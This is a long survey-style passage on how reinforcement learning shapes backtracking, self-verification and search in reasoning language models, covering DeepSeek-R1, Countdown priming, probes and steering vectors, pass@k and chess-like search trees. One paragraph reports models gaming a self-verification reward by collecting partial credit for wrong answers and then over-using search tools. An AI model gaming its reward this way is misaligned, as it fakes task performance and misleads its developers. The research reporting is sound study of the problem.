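On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The gains came mainly from hard problems. On a standard collection of competition problems, accuracy at the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90%.

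The answers also grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. To track the style of reasoning, Guo and colleagues had three people list reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "however", "retry", "verify" and "check". By the end of training, the model used these words five to seven times as often as at the start. Part of that rise probably reflects longer answers, not more frequent checking for a given length.

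The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. While trying to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x, one intermediate version of the model squares both sides, rearranges, and then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation, with the same first step.

Guo and colleagues take the late spike as a sign that models learn different forms of reflection at different stages. But they also raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and they attribute a jump in accuracy and length to that change. The higher limit leaves more room to restart, so it may explain part of the spike.

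The finished DeepSeek-R1 also varied its effort. On 366 competition problems from 2024, it used under 7,000 tokens on the simple ones and over 18,000 on the hardest, and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 did and barely improved the result. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's inability to backtrack, though the rest of the two models' training also differed. Voting among separate attempts still helped DeepSeek-R1 after its training, raising its competition score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

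The method failed on the first base models that Guo and colleagues tried, which had 7 and 16 billion parameters. These models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer, and their competition scores did not improve. Models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data also included many worked solutions, so the reward may have strengthened behaviors the model already had.

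The DeepSeek-R1 paper also reports an attempt to use an outside search loop in training. A program ran Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps, guided by a trained evaluator, and its solutions became training data for both the model and the evaluator. But text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and when the program limited the number of branches, the search got stuck in local optima. It was also hard to train the evaluator to score partial solutions accurately. Rewarding final answers didn't require defining a step or training an evaluator to score it.

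### Two small models under the same training

Reinforcement learning brings out backtracking in some models but not others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown puzzles, half with three numbers and half with four.

Both models were trained in the same way for 250 steps, with four answers per puzzle, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. The training used PPO, which was more stable here than GRPO, although the results looked similar. Both models did poorly at first. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy. Llama finished at about 30%.

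To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, count four behaviours in the outputs:

- backtracking, or dropping an approach that has failed
- verification, or checking a result against the goal
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen's gains coincided with verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout training. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen produced all four behaviours more often than Llama did, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

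That is only a correlation, so the next experiments changed the starting models. Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen behaviours, trained Llama on 1,000 of them, which they call priming, and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

| What Llama saw before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 30% |
| Solutions with backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | as good as Qwen or better |
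| The same behaviours, but every solution wrong | as good as with right solutions |
| An empty chain of thought | about 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as the real solutions | about 30–35% |

The result with placeholder text shows that longer output alone is not enough. Llama needed examples of what a search looks like, but the result with wrong solutions shows that it didn't need correct ones to copy. The reward then taught it to search well. Priming could also remove these behaviours, as Qwen stopped exploring them after training on empty chains of thought.

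All five kinds of behaviour data included backtracking, so the experiment does not show whether examples of verification or subgoals alone would have been enough.

When Llama had first been trained on examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the examples had paired it only with backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other behaviours. Countdown suits trial and error because it is easy to compare a result with the target.

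Early in training, Qwen wrote out verdicts on its attempts, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it wrote one attempt after another until one was right, without commenting on them. Each new attempt still shows that the model had rejected the last one, but the evaluation itself had moved from the text into the network's activations. The reward gave the model no incentive to keep writing it out.

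Countdown examples might teach skills that work only in Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing Llama's pretraining data. They searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. They selected documents that did contain these behaviours, had a larger model rewrite them as questions with written-out reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After the usual reinforcement learning, this Llama did about as well as Qwen. A control version, pretrained on the same amount of mathematics without these behaviours, improved only a little.

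### How much backtracking to demonstrate

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much backtracking training examples should contain. They generated solutions with a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good step, and trained models on them before reinforcement learning. The table gives the final accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. ARC-1D is a set of puzzles about finding the rule that transforms a row of numbers.

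| Wrong turns per example | ARC-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 37.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 85.3% | 63.0% | 23.4% |
| 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 87.2% | 48.2% | 25.2% |
| 3 (Sudoku: 10) | 82.6% | 44.4% | 26.9% |

Scores on the easiest task were highest when the examples contained no wrong turns. Countdown scores were highest with one wrong turn, and Sudoku scores with five or more. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, except that they scored higher on Sudoku with five wrong turns than with ten. The Sudoku runs were erratic, though. Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.9% after examples with five wrong turns and 0.0% after examples with either one or ten.

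When reinforcement learning on Sudoku used no examples, the average reward stayed at 0.1, the amount the model earned just for correct formatting. In most of the eight tasks that Cai and colleagues tried, reinforcement learning alone produced straight-line reasoning with no backtracking. In Countdown the model did backtrack, but usually by redoing the whole calculation instead of finding the mistake. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't reliably produce search, at least in a model with 3 billion parameters.

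Cai and colleagues also confirmed that examples with wrong answers can help, but only if the search in each example is about the puzzle it is paired with. When they shuffled the examples so that each puzzle came with the solution to a different one, later training barely worked.

### A theorem about dead ends

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves for a simple case that reinforcement learning teaches efficient backtracking and that imitating perfect solutions does not. The paper models reasoning as a walk through a network. From a starting point, the walker reaches a fork with *W* branches, one of which ends at the target while the others are dead ends. Each branch contains *K* obstacles in a row, and each obstacle is a pair of points joined by *L* parallel edges. Any of the *L* edges takes the walker forward, but going backward is harder, because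 at the near side of each obstacle only one edge continues the retreat and *L* edges lead forward again.

The walker is a very simple language model. It chooses its next move based only on its current edge and direction, not on its earlier path or the target. Wei and Kim assume that pretraining has taught it exactly which moves are possible, and that it initially chooses among them with equal probability.

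Imitation training shows the walker shortest paths from the start to the ends of the branches, so it learns to go forward with near certainty. These paths contain no backward moves, so training never changes what the walker does when it is facing backward. With five parallel edges, a retreating walker has a 5/6 × 1/6 chance, or about 14%, of getting past each obstacle. If it fails, it turns around, runs to the dead end, and has to start the retreat again, so getting out of a wrong branch takes *K* successes in a row.

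In reinforcement learning, the walker moves until it reaches the target, then receives a reward of 1 minus a penalty for every step. Wrong branches now reduce the reward by adding steps, and the walker loses the least by leaving them directly. Wei and Kim prove that the walker learns to keep going forward when it faces forward and backward when it faces backward.

| Training | Expected steps to reach the target grow like |
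|---|---|
| Imitating shortest paths | *W* × *L*^*K* |
| Reinforcement learning | *W* × *K* |
| Imitating the walks of the reinforcement-learned model | *W* × *K* |
| Imitating shortest paths, plus a program that blocks repeated moves | *W* × *K* × *L* |

In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 obstacles per branch and 5 parallel edges, the reinforcement-learned walker needed about 900 steps. For the imitator, *L*^*K* alone is about 30 billion.

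Imitation works well if the examples include backtracking, so the problem is the perfect solutions, not imitation itself. A scaffold that only records which moves the walker has made also removes nearly all of the disadvantage, with no further training (see the last two rows of the table).

The proof depends on several simplifications. It assumes idealised training, in which every weight moves at a constant speed in whichever direction improves the reward. An outside checker stops the walker when it reaches the target, so the walker never has to recognise the target itself, and the theorem covers backtracking but not self-verification. The pretrained walker also already retreats some of the time, so the reward only has to strengthen backtracking, as it did with Qwen.

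The argument depends on the length penalty as well as the outcome reward, because every walk continues until it reaches the target and so earns the same reward for arriving. Only the penalty distinguishes a good walk from a bad one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a maximum length but no length penalty. Wei and Kim expect a maximum length to have the same effect, but they have not proved it.

That difference may help explain why DeepSeek's training produced wasteful search. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) found a regular structure in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. The model restates the problem, breaks it down to reach a first solution, and then goes over that solution repeatedly before answering. Some of the later rounds try a new approach, but many return to one it has already considered, which the paper calls rumination. Each problem had a best range of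 lengths, and accuracy was substantially lower in chains that ran past it. A reward that doesn't depend on length does little to discourage repeated checks of the same result.

### Training a model to check as well as solve

If self-checking arises only as a by-product of solving, a model may get much better at solving problems without getting much better at judging solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the two skills separately. One copy of each model got a reward for solving mathematics problems. Another got a reward only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. A third alternated between the two tasks. All three used GRPO for 1,000 steps with groups of eight.

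| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, trained to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Problems solved, trained to judge | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Problems solved, alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| Judging accuracy before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Judging accuracy, trained to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Judging accuracy, trained to judge | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

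Training to solve problems did not change the smallest model's ability to judge answers, and it made the middle one's worse. Training to judge answers improved judgement in all three models, and they solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve. They also wrote less, with the largest averaging 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for its counterpart trained to solve. Chen and colleagues suggest that a better judge recognises when its own solution is going wrong and so avoids pointless checks. As evidence, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions, and the model trained to judge recovered from them more often. A simpler explanation may also contribute. A model often has to work through a problem to judge an answer to it, so rewarding correct judgements also rewards that work.

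However, the separation between the two skills may fade as models grow. For the largest model, training to solve improved judgement by 4.4 points and training to judge improved it by 5.0. The solving gains were also small for both kinds of training, so training to judge did not have to achieve much to match standard training. Voting over many of the smallest model's answers to competition problems gave a score of 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. Chen and colleagues did not test models above 7 billion parameters or tasks outside mathematics.

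Shao and colleagues alternated in the same way, at a much larger scale, when they trained DeepSeekMath-V2. Other work trains more parts of the search into one model. *ThinkTwice* (2026) rewards a model both for solving a problem and for refining its own first answer, with no signal about whether that first answer was right. ParaGator, the method in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), has a model write several candidate solutions, then read them all and write a final one. It rewards the candidates as a set for containing a right answer, which encourages variety. It rewards the final answer separately, which trains the model to do what the selection rule does in best-of-N.

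Rewarding self-checking directly again gives models loopholes to exploit. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a self-verification reward for models that answer questions about images using search tools. When the extra rewards were added to the reward for a right answer, models collected partial credit for wrong answers. Multiplying the rewards together stopped that, because a wrong answer then earned nothing. But one of the rewards was for well-aimed searches, so the models next learned to search on nearly every question, and the team had to add another factor to discourage unnecessary searches. The complete reward improved accuracy and made tool use more efficient.

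*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) comes closest to rewarding backtracking itself. Its agents work on long tasks and can return to an earlier state with a short written lesson from the branch they abandon. The reward for the lesson is the agent's progress after returning minus the progress the abandoned branch made from the same state. An agent can therefore earn credit for a useful lesson even if it fails the task, and an empty lesson earns nothing extra just because the task succeeded. The method needs an environment that can measure partial progress, the kind of evaluator DeepSeek found too hard to build for reasoning in general.

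## What the base model already had and what training added

Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model occasionally backtracked before any reinforcement learning, while their Llama model needed examples before reinforcement learning could help it. So training may mostly strengthen abilities that a base model already has. It could also build new parts of a search, such as an evaluator that recognises a failed attempt. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have tested base models for reflection, looked in their activations for the mechanisms behind backtracking, and checked whether a base model given enough samples can match a trained one.

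### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, already reflects a little. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it 500 mathematics problems in R1-Zero's template, and some of its answers included "Aha", "wait" or a remark about verifying the problem. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it stopped, wrote that it was overthinking, and tried again. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but more reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

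Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in GRPO that may partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer. The algorithm divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 200.

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI traced this ability back through pretraining by testing 40 copies of the open model OLMo-2, which its developers had saved and published at many stages of training. The company built six tests from existing question sets. In one version, each question came with a chain of thought containing a planted error that led to a wrong answer. In another, it came with the model's own earlier wrong attempt. The company then added "Wait," to the end and let the model continue.

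That gave 240 combinations of model copy and test. The model reflected on the planted error at least once in 231 of them, and on its own mistake at least once in 154. Accuracy rose with the amount of pretraining (a correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of the computation used). But one success per test is a weak standard, and the testers wrote the "Wait," themselves. These results show that a partly trained base model can sometimes fix an error when prompted to reconsider, but not that it would reconsider unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B seldom does, although its activations already differ when it reflects.

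Reinforcement learning seldom introduces the word "wait" itself. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often 120 models and checkpoints used it on mathematics problems.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Imitating written-out reasoning, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
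| Reinforcement learning, from a model that already uses the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

Across the 18 runs in the first row, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. One of those models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, solved 91.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. It did not substitute similar phrases such as "hold on". OLMo-3's use of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a late stage of pretraining whose data included chains of thought. Reinforcement learning on the finished base model then raised it to about 12.7.

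A model can abandon an approach without writing "wait", as Qwen did on Countdown, so the counts miss some of this behaviour. They do show that the meaning of "base model" has changed, since all four base models in the recent Qwen3.5 family write "wait" before any further training. A new base model that reflects may have learned to do so from an older reasoning model's output, so older base models give cleaner evidence about what models learn from ordinary text.

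### A signal that the base model does not act on

Researchers can use two tools to look for these abilities inside a network. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the network's activations. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers added to the activations while the model writes, to make some behaviour more common.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, made steering vectors for backtracking. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. They had GPT-4o mark where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 chains, then ran the same text through both models and recorded the activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start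 of the preceding sentence. Each steering vector is the average of these activations minus the average for sentences in general.

The vector computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the vector computed from the reasoning model had about the same effect. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Apparently the base model already represents something that tends to come before a backtrack, and imitation training connected that representation to backtracking.

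Ward and colleagues found that the vector does not directly raise the probability of the word "wait", and that it worked better than random noise or vectors made from other kinds of reasoning step. But nobody knows what it represents. It is active through much of the text, often with no backtrack following, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. So it does not closely match an evaluator's judgment that an attempt has failed, and Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that act together. They tested only one pair of models, and the reasoning model was trained by imitation, so the result provides little direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

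### Three attention heads that check an answer

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, with the same two rewards as R1-Zero. The model settled into a rigid routine of writing one attempt after another and labelling each with either "this works" or "not" and the target number. This made it easy to study. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, for example, it rejected four combinations before it reached 40 × 14 / 20.

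In most layers, a linear probe on the activations just before the label predicted with above 90% accuracy whether the attempt had reached the target. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could change the label, so that the model labeled a wrong attempt a success or a right one a failure.

Comparing an attempt with the target seems to depend on attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the model's 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the prompt when an attempt was right. On 300 puzzles that the model had solved, turning off all 33 heads, or just three of them, nearly always stopped it from recognising its correct answer. The model labelled right answers as wrong and kept searching indefinitely.

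Lee and colleagues then repeated the test on the base model, with five worked examples in the prompt. Turning off the 33 heads again disrupted the check almost every time, but turning off the three did so less reliably. So the base model already had a way to compare an attempt with a target, and reinforcement learning probably concentrated it in fewer heads. Turning off other sets of heads also disrupted the check, so the three are a critical part of the mechanism but not all of it. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model trained by imitation, turning off similar heads mostly delayed the right verdict, and the model would first reject a correct answer and then accept it.

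These heads look up the target number in the prompt, but most mathematics problems don't provide one. The evidence for those problems is thinner, but *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about errors in arithmetic reasoning. It finds that reinforcement learning changes the distribution of the model's final outputs but not its internal representations of those errors.

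### A base model nudged at the right moments

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to turn a base model into a reasoning model without changing its weights. Their method had two preparation stages, then a generation loop.

1. They recorded the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its chains of thought, and trained a small network to sort them into 5 to 15 categories. Each category is meant to be a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
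2. They made one steering vector per category for the *base* model. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model, found the tokens where the two models predicted different continuations, and adjusted the vectors until the base model predicted the reasoning model's token more often. Another small network learned how strongly to apply each vector.
3. The base model then answered new questions, with the reasoning model running alongside it. If both predicted the same next token, the program kept it.
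4. If they disagreed, the program read the reasoning model's activations, picked the most active category, and added that category's vector to the base model's activations.

The measure of success is the share of the gap between the two models that the nudged model closes:

recovery = (nudged − base) / (reasoning − base).

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for four of the nine pairs of models. Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

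| Reasoning model | Base | Nudged | Reasoning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the paper reports an average recovery of about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by imitation, though the twelve individual figures for the imitation models average nearer 8.5%. The program nudged only 5–12% of tokens for the reinforcement-learning models, but 12–24% for the imitation models.

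Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones. Kou and colleagues' counts fit this, since Open-Reasoner-Zero kept its base model's vocabulary and the imitation models picked up their teacher's "wait". But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could also mean that the method for making vectors works badly on the imitation models. The distinction also shrinks in larger models. The two smallest imitation models recovered almost nothing, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones recovered 12–32%, perhaps because larger base models already know more of what the teacher does.

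They also randomized parts of the method to see which ones mattered. For the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero models, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing the category at random cut this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the models worse than the unaided base model. Nudging at random positions widened the gap by 8% for the small model but closed 28% of it for the large one, so some of the large model's gain did not depend on timing.

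The experiment leaves the timing largely unexplained because the reasoning model still runs at every token. It processes the whole text so far, including any mistake, and computes what it would write next. If reinforcement learning had given it a much better evaluator, that evaluator's output would affect the base model through the choice of when to intervene and which vector to use, and the result would still be attributed to old abilities plus new timing. The program also uses the disagreement test to find exactly where the base model is about to depart from the reasoning model's path. The result supports the narrower claim that a base model can often carry out a certain kind of step once something else has determined that the step is due. A stronger test would drop the reasoning model and use a small classifier to choose the interventions from the base model's own activations.

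All the tests were in mathematics. Some of the gap between base and reasoning models may have little to do with reasoning, because a base model may know how to solve a problem but fail to present its answer as the prompt template requires. Qwen2.5-32B scored 61% on MATH-500 in this experiment but 10.8% in Kou and colleagues' test, which used Open-Reasoner-Zero's template.

### Whether many samples from the base model would do as well

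If reinforcement learning only teaches a model to use abilities it already has, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* independent answers is right. Best-of-N with a perfect evaluator would get the same score when *N* = *k*. If each answer to a problem is right with probability *p*, the chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

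This measure can fall while ordinary accuracy rises, for example if training makes a model almost certain to solve the easier half of a test's problems but even less likely to solve the harder half.

| | Chance per answer, easier half | Chance per answer, harder half | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.2% | 45% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were ahead at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

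Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and 24 had at least one sound chain that led to the right answer. They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. That is the most direct evidence that training added no new ways of reasoning, but it comes from 16 answers to each of two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought beat its base model at every value of *k*.

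Pass@k measures whether any of k attempts reaches the right answer, so it is a weak measure of search. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts may have taken a direct path and been lucky at each step, whereas a trained model may have tried something, rejected it and gone back. Both would count as able to solve the problem under pass@256.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can produce a new ability. In a five-step problem, raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of a full solution from 0.24% to 17%. They trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, such as combining two three-letter codes by a fixed rule, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the tasks that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training,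 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. Some Llama and Gemma models also got worse at single operations they had mastered.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being able to solve a problem. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues would say the model already had the ability, while Wang and colleagues would say a success nobody would see in practice doesn't count as ability. Wang and colleagues' standard is more useful for a search that runs inside a single answer, because such a search can't start over a thousand times.

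Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the falling scores to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Training usually samples eight answers per problem. If even one is right, the model's chance of solving that problem within 256 attempts is already close to 100%, so more training on it can barely raise pass@256 but can make the model's answers more alike. On two sets of hard problems, continuing from the fifth pass through the training data to the twentieth raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

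They also tracked the problems that the base model never solved in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved. To counter this, they updated Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly on problems where all eight answers failed. Standard GRPO learns nothing from such a group, so they gave wrong answers a negative reward, which makes the failed attempts less likely.

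| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | 2025 Invitational, pass@1 | 2025 Invitational, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Standard GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Mainly on unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The 10-point gain in the last column is three problems out of 30. On the other two problem sets, the new method's pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the base model's. So the new method largely prevents the losses, but the evidence for an overall expansion is weak.

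Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to address the all-failed groups. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged across five models, final pass@256 was 9.8 points above the starting model with this method and 0.5 points below it with reinforcement learning alone. This shows that a combined method can go beyond the base model, but it also supports Yue and colleagues' original contrast, since the new solutions came from the teacher.

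The loss of variety also matters for scaffolds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helps when a model's most common answer to a problem is already right, but can harm the model when the right answer is among its answers but isn't the most common. Repeated sampling and an outside evaluator are most useful on problems of the second kind, so training that improves a model's single answers can make it a worse proposer in an outside loop.

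## Whether the written search decides the answer

Reinforcement learning produces models that write out attempts, checks and changes of direction. This text is a search only if it affects the model's choice. A model could settle on an answer in its activations and write text that only resembles a search, or it could write a real search and then ignore part of it. Researchers test this by predicting a model's choices from its text, and by deleting parts of the text to see whether the answer changes.

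### Search trees from a board game

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, did both with a game called four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Chess would have been a worse test, because models may remember good chess moves from their training data instead of planning them.

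The team ran a tournament among 27 models in which each pair played four games, 1,404 in all. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, outsiders can see at most a summary of the chain of thought. The analysis therefore covers the 9,696 chains of thought written by the other 14, which include DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

GPT-5 turned each chain into a tree. For example, if a model considers playing at (2,4), names (1,3) and (2,2) as possible replies, and also considers (0,3) without looking further, the tree has two first moves, and (2,4) has two branches. As a check, a person built trees by hand for 140 chains. GPT-5's tree matched the human one exactly in 75% of them, and the rest typically differed by a single move.

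The trees were shallow, with the deepest line averaging 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves. The model with the deepest trees averaged 3.48. Earlier research estimated that human players of the same game look 4 to 6 moves ahead, but it inferred this from their moves, not from anything they wrote, so the comparison is rough.

### Which moves the trees predict

Chen, Li and colleagues then compared ways of using a tree to predict the move that the model played. The versions differ in which positions they score, but all use the same formula. It counts useful patterns for the player, such as two or three pieces in an unblocked line, subtracts the opponent's, and adds credit for central pieces.

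Full look-ahead scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. The myopic version scores only the positions immediately after each first move and ignores everything deeper. A third version mixes the two:

value = (1 − γ) × the position's own score + γ × its value after the best reply.

Setting γ = 0 gives the myopic version, and γ = 1 gives full look-ahead. Here is an invented example with two first moves.

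| First move | Score right after it | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

The myopic version gives the highest value to A, and full look-ahead gives it to B. The mixed version switches from A to B when γ rises above 0.25. Each version assigns each move a probability proportional to *e* raised to the move's value. A's probability is 88% under the myopic version and about 0.2% under full look-ahead. The version that fits best is the one that gives the highest probabilities to the moves the model played over many turns.

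The myopic version fitted better than full look-ahead for all 13 models that had enough usable trees. When the two predicted different moves, the myopic version was right on 1,236 turns and full look-ahead on 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model.

The scoring formula came from research on human players, so it might have suited shallow positions better than deep ones. To check, the team replaced it with plain counts of each side's pieces in every possible line of four. The myopic version still fitted better for all 13, but γ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and for both settings of GPT-OSS-120B, so those models may make some use of the deeper moves.

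"Myopic" also understates how much the models take into account. The formula counts the opponent's unblocked lines, so a position where the opponent is about to win scores badly without the step of look-ahead needed to work out the reply. The models that won more gave the opponent's threats more weight relative to their own threats.

### Deleting parts of the text

A good prediction of the move doesn't prove that the text caused it, so Chen, Li and colleagues edited the chains of thought of three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with its role and the moves considered in it. The team then deleted some paragraphs, put the shortened text back into the original model's context as if that model had just finished thinking, and had it name a move immediately.

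| Text deleted | Moves that changed, in each of the three models |
|---|---|
| The announcement of the final decision | between 0.0% and 2.1% |
| The announcement and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The announcement and everything about the largest rejected branch | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The announcement and the chosen branch, except paragraphs that consider only the model's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
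| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that consider only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The text does affect the choice, since the models often played a different move when the discussion of their chosen move was removed. But restoring just the shallowest paragraphs brought back nearly all the original moves, and restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's replies brought back almost no more.

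The deletion experiment restores paragraphs that mention only the first move. A paragraph that concludes "this move looks strong" is therefore restored even if a long look-ahead produced that verdict, so the result shows only that the model did not need to reread its look-ahead. The look-ahead could still have influenced the verdict when the model first wrote it, and the move predictions are better evidence on that question.

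The second row of the table shows that in 40–68% of turns, the model played the same move even with all discussion of that move removed. The description of the board at the start of the text, plus whatever the network computed before answering, was apparently enough.

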